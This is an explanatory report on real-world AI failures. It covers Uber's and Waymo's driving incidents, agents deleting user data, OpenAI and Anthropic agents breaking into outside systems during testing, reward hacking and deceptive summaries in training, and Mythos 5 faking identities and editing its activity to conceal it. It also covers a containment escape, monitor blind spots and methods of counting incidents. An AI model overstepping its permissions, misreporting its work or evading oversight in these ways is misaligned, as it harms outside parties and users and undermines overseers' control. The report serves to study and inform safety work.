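Uber deliberately delayed braking because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. After detecting an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over, though it didn't alert her when the second began. It would then brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision without decelerating faster than 7 metres per second squared. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. The car was travelling at 39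 mph when it hit Herzberg.

Uber had also set the Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever the test software was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement with its standard system switched on. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed ideal sensors and has an interest in the result, but a test-track reconstruction by Thatcham Research in Britain also found that the standard car either avoided a dummy or slowed significantly.

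The human operator, who was there as a backup, also failed. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. It named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate safety culture, Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing factors.

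The system around the operator was also flawed. Uber relied on her to catch whatever the software missed, but people are very poor at watching for rare failures. The NTSB notes that operators become more complacent as automation gets more reliable. Uber had made this worse about five months before the crash by cutting the operators in each car from two to one. Its cars had cameras facing the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the footage. When they did, between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones.

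After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed and to allow for people crossing anywhere. The company also stopped suppressing emergency braking, left Volvo's system on and put a second person back in the car. In Uber's simulation, the car with the new software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided Herzberg.

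### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs driverless taxis. In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, began an investigation after the media reported that one of the taxis had driven around a stopped school bus in Atlanta. The taxi stopped at first, then steered around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and passed the extended stop arm on the other side.

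The school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 similar violations by late November. Tanya Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it would stop operating at school times, as the district had requested, and whether it had a software fix. Waymo announced a recall in December but refused to suspend service, saying its recent fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The recall covered 3,067 vehicles and required no trip to a garage. Waymo told NHTSA that all the vehicles had received the new software by 17 November.

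The violations continued, and by late January Austin had counted 23 and Atlanta nine (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). One Austin violation, on 12 January, had a different immediate cause, which the NTSB describes in its preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The taxi stopped for the bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the taxi drove past while the stop arms were still out.

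In this case the software correctly stopped, but the human backup then gave it the wrong answer. The software still needed help to recognise flashing lights and a stop arm, which is a failure of competence. Waymo plainly wanted its cars to obey the law, so its objective was not at fault. The cause of the earlier violations is harder to identify, because the public recall documents describe what the software might do but not why.

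In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, a review of whether a recall worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after the date on which Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The fix did not eliminate the problem, but it may have made incidents less frequent, since the faulty software had been in use for only about three months and the period after the fix was longer. The total number of incidents is not public, as Bot Mutiny (2026) points out, so outsiders cannot compare the rates. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. NHTSA has not reached a conclusion.

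These violations are rare relative to how much the taxis drive. In January Waymo's chief safety officer wrote that they safely navigate "thousands" of encounters with school buses each week. If that means at least 2,000, they had about 40,000 in the first 20 weeks of the school year, and the 32 violations recorded in Austin and Atlanta come to fewer than one per 1,000. The true rate is probably higher, because other cities may have missed some violations and many of the buses would not have been loading children. Human drivers also break this law. They drove five of the six vehicles that passed the Austin bus on 12 January.

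Waymo claims that its vehicles have 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers, according to the aggregator HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix as New Crash Involving Child Raises Safety Concerns*. The comparison depends on matching the roads and conditions fairly. In January 2026 a Waymo hit a child who ran out from behind a parked car near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. The company says the taxi braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, and estimates from its model that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. NHTSA is investigating that crash separately. If Waymo's figures are right, its taxis may be safer than human drivers overall and still have a dangerous weakness around school buses, which would barely show up in an average over millions of miles.

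### Would more capable systems have done better?

These failures suggest that designers leave important things out of a specification, sometimes things they already know. They are poor evidence that AI systems develop aims that conflict with their designers', because none of these systems needed anything like a goal of its own to do harm, and the health program and the recruiting tool only scored people.

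More capable software would have helped with some of the faults. Software that recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian could have predicted her path, and a Waymo that could read a bus's signals would not have needed help with them. But a more capable program for predicting costs would still have passed over the same patients. To find that fault, somebody had to compare the program's scores with a measure of illness, which it was not designed to predict.

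Measuring the problem made it possible to correct it in health care and, at least in simulation, at Uber. Amazon found the bias in its hiring tool but could not be confident of removing it, and Waymo's first fix was incomplete. Austin's school district could show that Waymo's cars were still committing violations because its buses carry cameras that record passing cars. A district without such cameras would have had much less to report.

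## What has gone wrong when AI agents act on real systems?

Unlike Waymo's software, which only drives a car, an AI agent built on a language model can do whatever its tools allow, such as running code, deleting files, sending messages or logging in to other computers. Since July 2025, agents have deleted data that their users wanted to keep and broken into the systems of companies unrelated to their tasks. Most of the serious cases happened in training or testing, not in public products, and in several the developers or testers had deliberately switched off some safeguards.

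### Agents in ordinary use

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an American software investor, was trying out Replit's agent, which builds software from plain-language requests. He had told it to make no more changes without his permission. It deleted his live database anyway, then wrongly reported that he could not get the data back. Lemkin posted publicly about the episode as it happened, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. Replit responded mainly by separating live databases from the ones its agent uses for development.

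Summer Yue, a safety director at Meta, had a similar experience in February 2026 with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that she had given control of her computer. She had asked it to suggest emails to delete and wait for her approval. According to Futurism, it nearly deleted her whole inbox while ignoring her instructions to stop. Yue is the only witness, but she had little reason to invent a story that embarrassed her. She thought the agent had lost her original instruction during compaction, a routine step in which an agent replaces a long record of its work with a short summary.

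Lemkin and Yue both relied on written instructions, which a model may not follow. An agent without permission to delete anything could not have done this damage, whether or not it followed its instructions.

The cause is much less clear in another case from February 2026. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the charting software matplotlib, rejected a change submitted by an OpenClaw agent. The agent then published a blog post attacking him. The agent's anonymous operator later came forward, but outsiders cannot be sure what the operator had asked for or how much of the attack the agent produced without direction. Lemieux and Abouzeid have low confidence that an agent acted autonomously, and low confidence in any explanation of why.

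At Meta in March 2026, an engineer asked an in-house agent to analyse a technical question from an internal forum. The agent posted its answer there without the engineer's approval, and the answer was wrong. Another employee followed it, and for almost two hours engineers could see company and user data they had no permission to view. Meta gave the incident the second-highest rating on its severity scale. A spokesperson confirmed the incident but said nobody had mishandled user data and that the agent "took no action aside from providing a response".

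That fairly describes how the data became exposed, since a person made the change, but it omits that the agent had posted publicly within the company when its user had only wanted help. Agents can also make the damaging change themselves. Futurism reports that an in-house Amazon coding tool contributed to at least two outages of the company's cloud service in 2025, in one case by deleting an entire coding environment.

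### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working through ExploitGym, a set of 898 computer-security exercises, and nobody had told them to attack a real company. According to Virtualization Review (2026), OpenAI had intentionally disabled the classifiers that restrict high-risk security work in its products. OpenAI was also not monitoring the agents' written reasoning.

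Lemieux and Abouzeid trace the episode to 12 May, when an agent in training left a note in an internal store of software packages, asking other agents for a missing file. More agents began to use the store as a message board, and two weeks later some reached the internet. An OpenAI team noticed problematic behaviour in late May, but the company did not respond adequately. The activity caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt the store, which erased the message board, but agents set the board up again on 8 July.

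Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents used the board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and gained administrator-level control over several groups of machines. Some agents separately copied private test data into a public dataset. Hugging Face's security system detected the first signs but did not alert the staff on call. The company disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible, and OpenAI made the connection four days later.

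Investigators agree that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face but disagree about why. Hugging Face concluded that the agents wanted to cheat and had inferred that the company held solutions to the exercises. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that agents most often joined the attack because they were curious about the scoring program and hoped to trick it. OpenAI reports that most of the agents already had the correct answer, but had written that the scoring program would also check whether they had used the intended method. The program made no such check, so on OpenAI's account the agents acted on a mistaken belief about how they would be scored.

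All three accounts describe reward hacking or attempts at it, and none requires the agents to have had any goal beyond a good result on the test. About 93% of the discussion on the board concerned 198 exercises that no model had ever solved. An agent given an impossible task cannot succeed legitimately, which may make it more likely to cheat.

The agents behaved differently. Some refused to take part, including one that wrote that the attack was "clearly unethical". Others wrote that it was outside the scope of their task but joined anyway. One hesitated, then went ahead when another agent posted that authorisation had arrived. A single research model was behind most of the attack, so some of these differences probably came from what each agent had read rather than from training. Testing one agent in isolation would have missed the effect of other agents' messages.

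### Other incidents in OpenAI's training

OpenAI and outside researchers soon found more cases. In September the company confirmed that a swarm of its agents had turned a little-known German wiki into a message board, as Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reported. Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found three cases from May and June in which agents probed public data providers for weaknesses after ordinary requests had failed. The targets included a university library and an Australian health agency, where the agent was trying to retrieve a file that was already public. None of the probes worked, and Transluce could link only two of the three to OpenAI.

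On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents involving US government websites (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Agents had found keys for retrieving data from the Department of Education, though they gathered only public information. Other agents had taken public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator, and posted it elsewhere without being instructed to. Transluce said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack an Education Department website, but OpenAI had not confirmed this. Both agencies reported finding no harm.

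Some of the alleged incidents abroad are more serious than the unwelcome collection of public data. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists the hacking of an Australian government website among the cases that came to light after the Hugging Face incident. A California lawsuit alleges that agents gained access to foreign government databases containing sensitive health information, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

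OpenAI also found agents deceiving the people they were supposed to help. In May, an internal model could not obtain some county earnings data, so it supplied nine figures and claimed to have copied them from a chart. While OpenAI was training GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its main models, instances of the model wrote summaries to help them continue long tasks, and some included instructions to hide mistakes. One instance proposed inventing historical data and being "transparent only if asked", and later instances often followed such instructions. OpenAI suspects that deceptive answers had earned higher rewards. A monitor that checked a fifth of the samples caught the problem six weeks later.

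This resembles the specification failures in earlier sections much more closely than the attack on Hugging Face does. If a scoring program cannot distinguish an invented figure from a real one, training will favour confidently inventing a figure over admitting failure. OpenAI's explanation is still a hypothesis, and Lemieux and Abouzeid rate their confidence in it as medium.

### Anthropic's four disclosures

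OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. It found three more cases and described them on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The models had been attempting capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player breaks into a machine to find a hidden piece of text. The models were told in their prompts that there was no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the exercises, had left the connection open. Anthropic was running the models with their usual safety training but without the classifiers and monitoring that protect its public products.

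Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target, so it attacked a real company with the same name. In each of the four runs, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the company was real, but continued the attack. It obtained credentials and gained access to a database holding several hundred rows of the company's data. According to Anthropic's later assessment, it also deleted records.

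Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public website, where it stayed for about an hour. The package ran on 15 real systems, including one that belonged to a security company. The model then used stolen credentials to enter that company's database. Early in the run, it had written that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". But it decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year as 2026, which was in fact the correct year.

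In the third case, an unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it inferred that the company was real. Anthropic reached two of the three affected organisations before publishing its report, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

Anthropic's first search had missed some transcripts. In September it disclosed a fourth case, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar or greater severity. This is somewhat reassuring, but the scan relied partly on Claude to judge its own transcripts.

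### Nineteen unsanctioned actions in a British test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran 122 security tests with internet access deliberately turned on and the developers' classifiers turned off. In ten of the runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took a total of 19 actions that AISI had not authorised.

| Model | Runs | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|
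| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 2 |
| Other models | 44 | 0 |

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and created fake identities to persuade one of them to approve the code. When someone challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. AISI's own controls did not stop the agent. Nobody suffered lasting damage because a maintainer refused the code and a member of the public who ran it did so in an isolated environment.

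AISI acknowledged that its "evaluation design choices and specific configurations" had enabled the incident "to some degree", according to The Record. Some faulty prompts led agents to reason that their exercise had no permitted solution. But other agents behaved the same way with correct prompts, so the faulty prompts cannot fully explain the behaviour. In August AISI could not yet tell whether the agent had understood that it was acting in the real world. Its analysis so far gave "a mixed picture", according to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances*.

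### Faulty tests or a faulty model?

In July Anthropic said its incidents were closer to "a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment. A harness is the software that connects a model to its task and tools. The explanation was plausible because the models had been told to break into something and falsely told that everything they could reach was offline. A human contestant given the same briefing might also have attacked the wrong machine. Anthropic found no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own.

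By September Anthropic had changed its explanation, attributing the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. The main evidence came from resampling, or restarting a model partway through a recorded run, often after altering the text it is given. When researchers made it clearer that Mythos 5 was on the real internet, the model acknowledged more risk of real harm but attacked about as often, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

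The researchers also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the individual outputs it had received from the computers, without the rest of the run. These copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real, so the model could evidently interpret the outputs correctly when no unfinished task depended on the answer. It was also more likely to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its reply.

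The other models' failures were different. Opus 4.7 had already accepted that its target was real but treated it as part of the exercise. When researchers added signs that nobody had authorised the attack, it attacked much less often. In July, Anthropic had presented the research model's decision to stop as an encouraging sign, but the decision was partly luck. When restarted from earlier points in its run, the model usually kept attacking.

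Anthropic still believes the operational explanation, that the incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been isolated from the internet. It also describes its models as staying narrowly within their tasks, without coordinating or concealing evidence. Mythos 5's conduct at AISI was worse on concealment, since it edited its earlier activity when challenged, but Anthropic's September assessment did not cover that incident.

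### AISI's investigation

In November, AISI published a fuller study of its incident, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers first asked whether the model would have stopped if it had known that its target was a real person, which they could not determine from the transcripts alone.

The researchers summarised the transcript of the attack up to the moment before Mythos 5 submitted its harmful code. The original summaries had misleadingly described real people as "personas", so the researchers replaced such wording with neutral language. They then added up to 16 clarifications, each suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise or that the internet was real. In one set of trials, the model continued the task from each version of the summary for up to 50 turns. Another program invented the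 computers' responses, and no action reached the real internet. The researchers ran 25 of these trials at each of nine levels of clarification, or 225 per model. In a separate set, they gave the model each version of the summary and asked it directly whether an attack would harm a real person and whether it was within scope.

After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 was more likely than not to answer that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But it continued attacking in every trial, even with all 16 clarifications. When the researchers added a section to the summary headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model continued in only three of 25 trials. An explicit order therefore changed its behaviour far more than information about harm did. However, 25 trials is a small sample, and a developer would normally put such an order in the prompt, where a model might give it more weight.

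Six of the seven models in the main comparison often went ahead in situations where they said, when asked directly, that real people would be harmed. "Went ahead" includes preparing for an attack as well as attempting or completing one. The six were Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 from Anthropic, and GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack. The result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between their answers and their conduct.

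The models gave poor arguments for treating the maintainer as simulated. One was that the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, but human programmers often include these. Another was that an exercise must have a solution and this was the only one left, which assumes that the situation was an exercise. The researchers identified 15 kinds of invalid argument, and every example they observed favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was not real, whereas random mistakes would be expected to favour both conclusions. Mythos 5 made these errors more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so a simple lack of ability is unlikely to explain them.

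The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to finish the task. They propose that training rewarded models for reaching conclusions that let them complete their work, whether or not the evidence supported those conclusions. Anthropic, which has access to the training records, found only partial support for this kind of explanation. Biased reasoning occurred during reinforcement learning but did not become more frequent as training went on. Adding exercises aimed at good conduct reduced it. Nobody has yet identified where it came from.

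### A hundred simulated exercises

The second half of the study tested whether the incident was isolated. AISI placed eight models in 100 simulated security exercises. Each exercise had a permitted target and began with a record of failed attempts to reach it. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider, and the main kind of reason it wrote for not trying when it did not.

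| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
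| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's score of zero is only partly reassuring, because the model mostly wrote that an attack would not work. A more capable model with the same dispositions might find one that would. The figure for Opus 4.8 may also be too low, because the model reached its text limit in 153 of 200 runs.

The low rates for Anthropic's newest models have a different weakness. These models were much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect that the exercise was a test of alignment, and a model that suspects a test may behave better. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement is real. Anthropic's own replication found a smaller improvement, with severely harmful actions in about 80% of runs for Mythos 5 and about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The two sets of tests used different exercises, and their results differ enough to suggest that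 neither reliably shows how the models behave elsewhere.

GPT-6 Astra's result is hard to interpret for the opposite reason. In 89% of its runs, the model wrote that its tools' responses were fabricated. It was correct, so its attacks may not predict what it would do to real people, and AISI therefore left it out of the main comparison in the first part of the study. Most of the other models, including Mythos 5, wrote this in fewer than 10% of runs.

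The study has further limits. All of its evidence comes from security exercises, where the task is to attack systems, so it doesn't show how the same models would behave when booking travel or writing software. Much of the evidence is the models' written reasoning and answers, which may not reflect what produced their behaviour. AISI also used Claude Opus 5, one of the models under test, to run the simulations and classify the results. Its researchers don't know in detail how the companies trained their models.

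Independent review matters because both organisations have a stake in the conclusions. AISI ran the test that went wrong, so it looks better if the fault was in the model than in its own controls. Anthropic had the opposite interest in July, which makes its September reversal more credible. The two organisations also shared findings while they worked. AISI is giving METR the transcripts for an independent review, and Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR to investigate its four incidents, initially for eight weeks.

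The experiments are strong evidence that Mythos 5 was not merely misinformed. If a false belief about its surroundings had caused the attack, correcting that belief should have prevented it, but in the simulation it did not. The operational faults still matter, because both the model and its surroundings had to fail for a real company to be harmed. Changing the model while keeping the exercises the same cut the rate of attempted attacks from 60% to zero. Changing a model's surroundings can also have a very large effect. OpenAI reported that harmful conduct fell a hundredfold when it ran its models with the software and safeguards used in its products.

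Isolation is easier to verify than an agent's dispositions, so it makes sense to improve isolation first. But agents in ordinary use need access to real systems, and an agent that manages an inbox can't be isolated from it. Monitoring may help less than developers hope. Anthropic found that its newer monitors for reviewing written reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's argument that everything was simulated led the monitor to the same conclusion. Its live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught such behaviour reliably.

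### Pauses and new safeguards

Anthropic stopped all of its security tests on 23 July, the day it found evidence that its models might have reached the internet. OpenAI has paused training twice, first for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack and again in late September, hours after the disclosure about government websites. After the second pause, OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards".

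The immediate reason for the second pause was probably a research model's escape from a restricted training environment on 20 September, rather than the government websites. OpenAI's incident report ties the pause to the escape, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The model gained limited internet access through a configuration error and contacted an outside chatbot. A monitor detected this, but TechSpot reports that the company's kill switch failed.

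OpenAI resumed training on 1 October with its models disconnected from the internet. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI addestra l'AI senza Internet dopo le evasioni degli agenti* describes the offline imitation OpenAI has built for them, with a search index, copies of web pages and a message board. Anthropic had made a similar change shortly before. Training offline has drawbacks, since browsing the real web helps agents improve, and a model trained in a copy of the internet might later have more reason to mistake the real one for a simulation.

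In November OpenAI introduced a central stop system called Control Room. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* explains that a model needs the system's permission to produce each response. If staff or a monitoring model decide to stop a task, the system withholds permission and the model stops responding within 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down, it blocks every request until it is working again. This default addresses the risk that a kill switch may not work when someone needs it. OpenAI was still extending the system beyond its research on the most advanced models.

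Anthropic admits that its pre-release tests did not reveal misalignment as severe as Mythos 5's. It has since added tests for biased reasoning and recklessness, including a misconfigured exercise with no permitted solution.

### Disclosure and the California lawsuit

Developers now report such incidents more regularly. On 16 September OpenAI adopted a framework that promises to favour transparency "even when significance is uncertain", according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. Anthropic is setting up a regular process with criteria for what it reports and when. Meta and Google have also disclosed that models reached external systems they should not have. But companies have often taken weeks or months to disclose incidents, and in some cases did so only after outside researchers found them.

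California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company had admitted to the attorney general's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing (NPR, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). OpenAI had publicly disclosed fewer cases. "Lost control" could cover anything from the attack on Hugging Face to a harmless message posted in the wrong place, so the total is a poor guide to how serious the incidents were.

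In its lawsuit, the state accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about safety, obstructing the state's investigation and creating a public nuisance. It is seeking financial penalties and an order requiring OpenAI to test and develop models safely. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem that "every major AI lab" had identified. Other companies' disclosures partly support that claim, but a shared problem doesn't excuse OpenAI for missing its own warnings for weeks. OpenAI has called the July attack a "warning shot" and acknowledged that it responded poorly to the early signs.

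On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators: METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. They will get access to unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each is assessing. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months to examine whether models might covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.

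In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi praised the choice of evaluators but objected that the agreements fall short of Sam Altman's September pledge to give outsiders the same access as employees. For example, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions.

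## How common are these failures, and can the counts be trusted?

Apart from a few experiments and audits, the cases so far are single events that somebody noticed and wrote about. Several organisations collect such events, and their totals range from fewer than a thousand to almost 19,000, mainly because they count different things.

### What counts as one entry

Anyone can submit a case to the AI Incident Database, but each submission needs sources, mostly news stories, and an editor reviews it. Each entry covers one event, however many stories were written about it. De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues downloaded the whole collection in November 2025 and found 1,256 incidents, backed by 6,163 news reports (*The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, 2026). By the end of July 2026, the database's incident numbers had reached 1618.

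The AI Incident Database assigned the last 148 of those numbers between May and July 2026, according to its own roundup. The first covers the wrong answer from Meta's in-house agent that exposed company data in March, and the next covers a fraud racket in Ahmedabad, so the database mixes unintended behaviour with deliberate misuse. Editors number incidents in the order they add them, so a quarter's count can rise because they added more entries, even if no more incidents happened. Sorting by the year of the incident avoids this. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) cites a count of 233 incidents for 2024, 56% more than the year before.

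The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects news automatically. The OECD says it lists about 18,700 incidents and hazards. A hazard is an event that could have led to harm but did not. An AI system writes each entry's summary and the reasons for its label. One entry describes Madison Square Garden in New York using facial recognition to profile celebrities and other guests. The software apparently did what its owner wanted, though people may well object to that use. Another entry, the OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), is a news story about another organisation's count of more than 300 incidents. The monitor recorded it as a single incident. The OECD also says that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news.

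Developers' own disclosures cover cases that never reach the news, but companies choose what to publish. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a September 2026 Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes. Most of these may be trivial, but the public record is still a small and unrepresentative part of what the companies have on file.

### Searching X for scheming

For *Scheming in the wild*, three researchers at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London collected posts on X from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. They used posts instead of news reports because they thought the news favoured deaths and human stories over technical mishaps. Each post had to name an AI product or company, contain a word suggesting misconduct or alarm, such as "sabotage" or "yikes", and include an image or a link to a shared chat.

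The researchers first had a cheap language model discard clearly irrelevant posts and keep any doubtful ones. Claude Opus 4.6 then read the remaining posts, including any text in screenshots, and scored each from 0 to 9 for the strength of its evidence. The researchers kept posts that scored at least 5 and merged those about the same event.

| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search | 3,391,950 |
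| Posts kept by the first model | 183,420 |
| Posts that scored 5 or more | 895 |
| Separate incidents | 698 |

Merging posts about the same incident matters because one story can spread widely. The near-deletion of Summer Yue's inbox accounts for 112 of the 895 posts but counts as one incident.

The researchers define scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, but they counted "scheming-related" incidents, a much wider class that requires only misalignment or covertness. An agent that openly deletes the wrong folder can therefore qualify. In one case, a user told Google's coding agent Antigravity to clear a cache, and it erased an entire drive that held years of photographs. Some other cases fit the definition of scheming better. In one, an agent running on the model Kimi failed to start Claude Opus as its user had asked, then pretended to be Opus for seven hours.

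A score of 5 means that a scheming-related explanation seems more likely than innocent ones, but the evidence is partial, the behaviour is minor or there is some doubt about credibility. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5. Only 30 scored 7 or more, and none scored 9. The only incident to score 8 involved the OpenClaw agent that published an attack on Scott Shambaugh.

The researchers concede that poor understanding of instructions might explain the more harmful cases, and that they cannot prove scheming in any single case. Press coverage often omitted these caveats. Common Dreams reported that chatbots were "increasingly going rogue" and scheming against their users, while Bordoloi (2026), in *Research finds AI 'scheming' is increasing*, denies that any AI system is scheming or lying. The count cannot settle this dispute because most of the cases would be included whether or not the systems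 were scheming.

### The fivefold rise

The researchers found 65 incidents in the first 32 days and 319 in the last 32, a 4.9-fold increase. To check whether people were just talking about the subject more, they compared the rise with two other trends on X. Posts that combined AI with a negative reaction rose 1.3-fold, and posts that passed the first model rose 1.7-fold. The share of screened posts that led to an incident therefore nearly tripled, from about 0.2% to 0.6%.

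They also fitted a statistical model to the daily counts. Incidents grew by about 47% a month before adjustment and roughly 27% a month after adjusting for both kinds of background discussion, which is still far more than chance would explain. A general wave of talk about AI is therefore unlikely to explain the whole increase. The model does not adjust for the number of people using agents, which may have grown after OpenClaw appeared in November 2025 and several companies released new models for coding and other agent work in February.

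The same team now runs the Loss of Control Observatory, which AISI funds. In August 2026 it announced more than 300 incidents for July, almost twice the June figure, and more than 1,600 for the year so far, according to Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026). The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) called this a record, but July's figure is close to the 319 incidents the team had already found in 32 days of February and March. If the method stayed the same, reports fell after the winter and then recovered, which is less alarming than the June and July figures alone suggest.

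### How far to trust the labels

A link to a shared chat is good evidence because the user cannot edit the conversation, while a screenshot is easier to fake or crop. The researchers told Claude to mark down jokes, advertising and implausible claims, but they did not routinely contact the people who posted. They compare their data to Britain's Yellow Card scheme, in which patients themselves report side effects of medicines. The comparison is fair, but it also shows the method's limits, because a Yellow Card report is a reason to investigate a medicine, not proof that it did harm.

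To test the scoring, two experts and nine language models rated the same 52 posts. Claude's scores agreed with the experts' combined verdict slightly better (0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement) than the experts agreed with each other (0.70). This suggests that Claude can apply the scoring rules. It doesn't show that most of the 895 posts are genuine, because Claude had to find a few hundred posts among 183,420. If it wrongly passed one irrelevant post in 200, it would produce about 900 false reports, as many as the study found in total. A test on 52 posts cannot detect an error that rare. Having people read a random sample of the 895 would be more informative.

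However, false reports alone would not easily explain the rise. If Claude's error rate stayed the same, false reports would have increased only 1.7-fold, in line with the number of posts it read. For them to explain the rise, the kind of post would have had to change as well.

The merging has faults too. The researchers' software had grouped five posts about Replit's agent as one incident, and on review they split them into five. According to their descriptions, two of the five are later reports of events already on the list, and one is a round-up of several companies' agents. The first of the five describes the deletion of a live database during a code freeze, and closely resembles the loss that Jason Lemkin reported in July 2025, before the study period began. Three or four surplus entries make little difference to a total of 698, but the team had singled out this group for "manual review",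 for which the appendix lists Claude Opus 4.6 as the tool. Smaller groups got no such review and could contain separate events that the software wrongly merged, so the true total might be higher or lower.

Language models now label much of this evidence. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a system that uses them to sort the AI Incident Database's reports, and a pilot study to compare eight models with two expert reviewers. In Petrova and Burden's tests of chatbots, a Claude model's scores correlated closely with people's (0.84), but Claude and the human raters rarely agreed on which specific faults a chatbot had shown. A total based on such labels may be roughly right even if the stated reasons for individual entries are wrong.

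### Design errors at work

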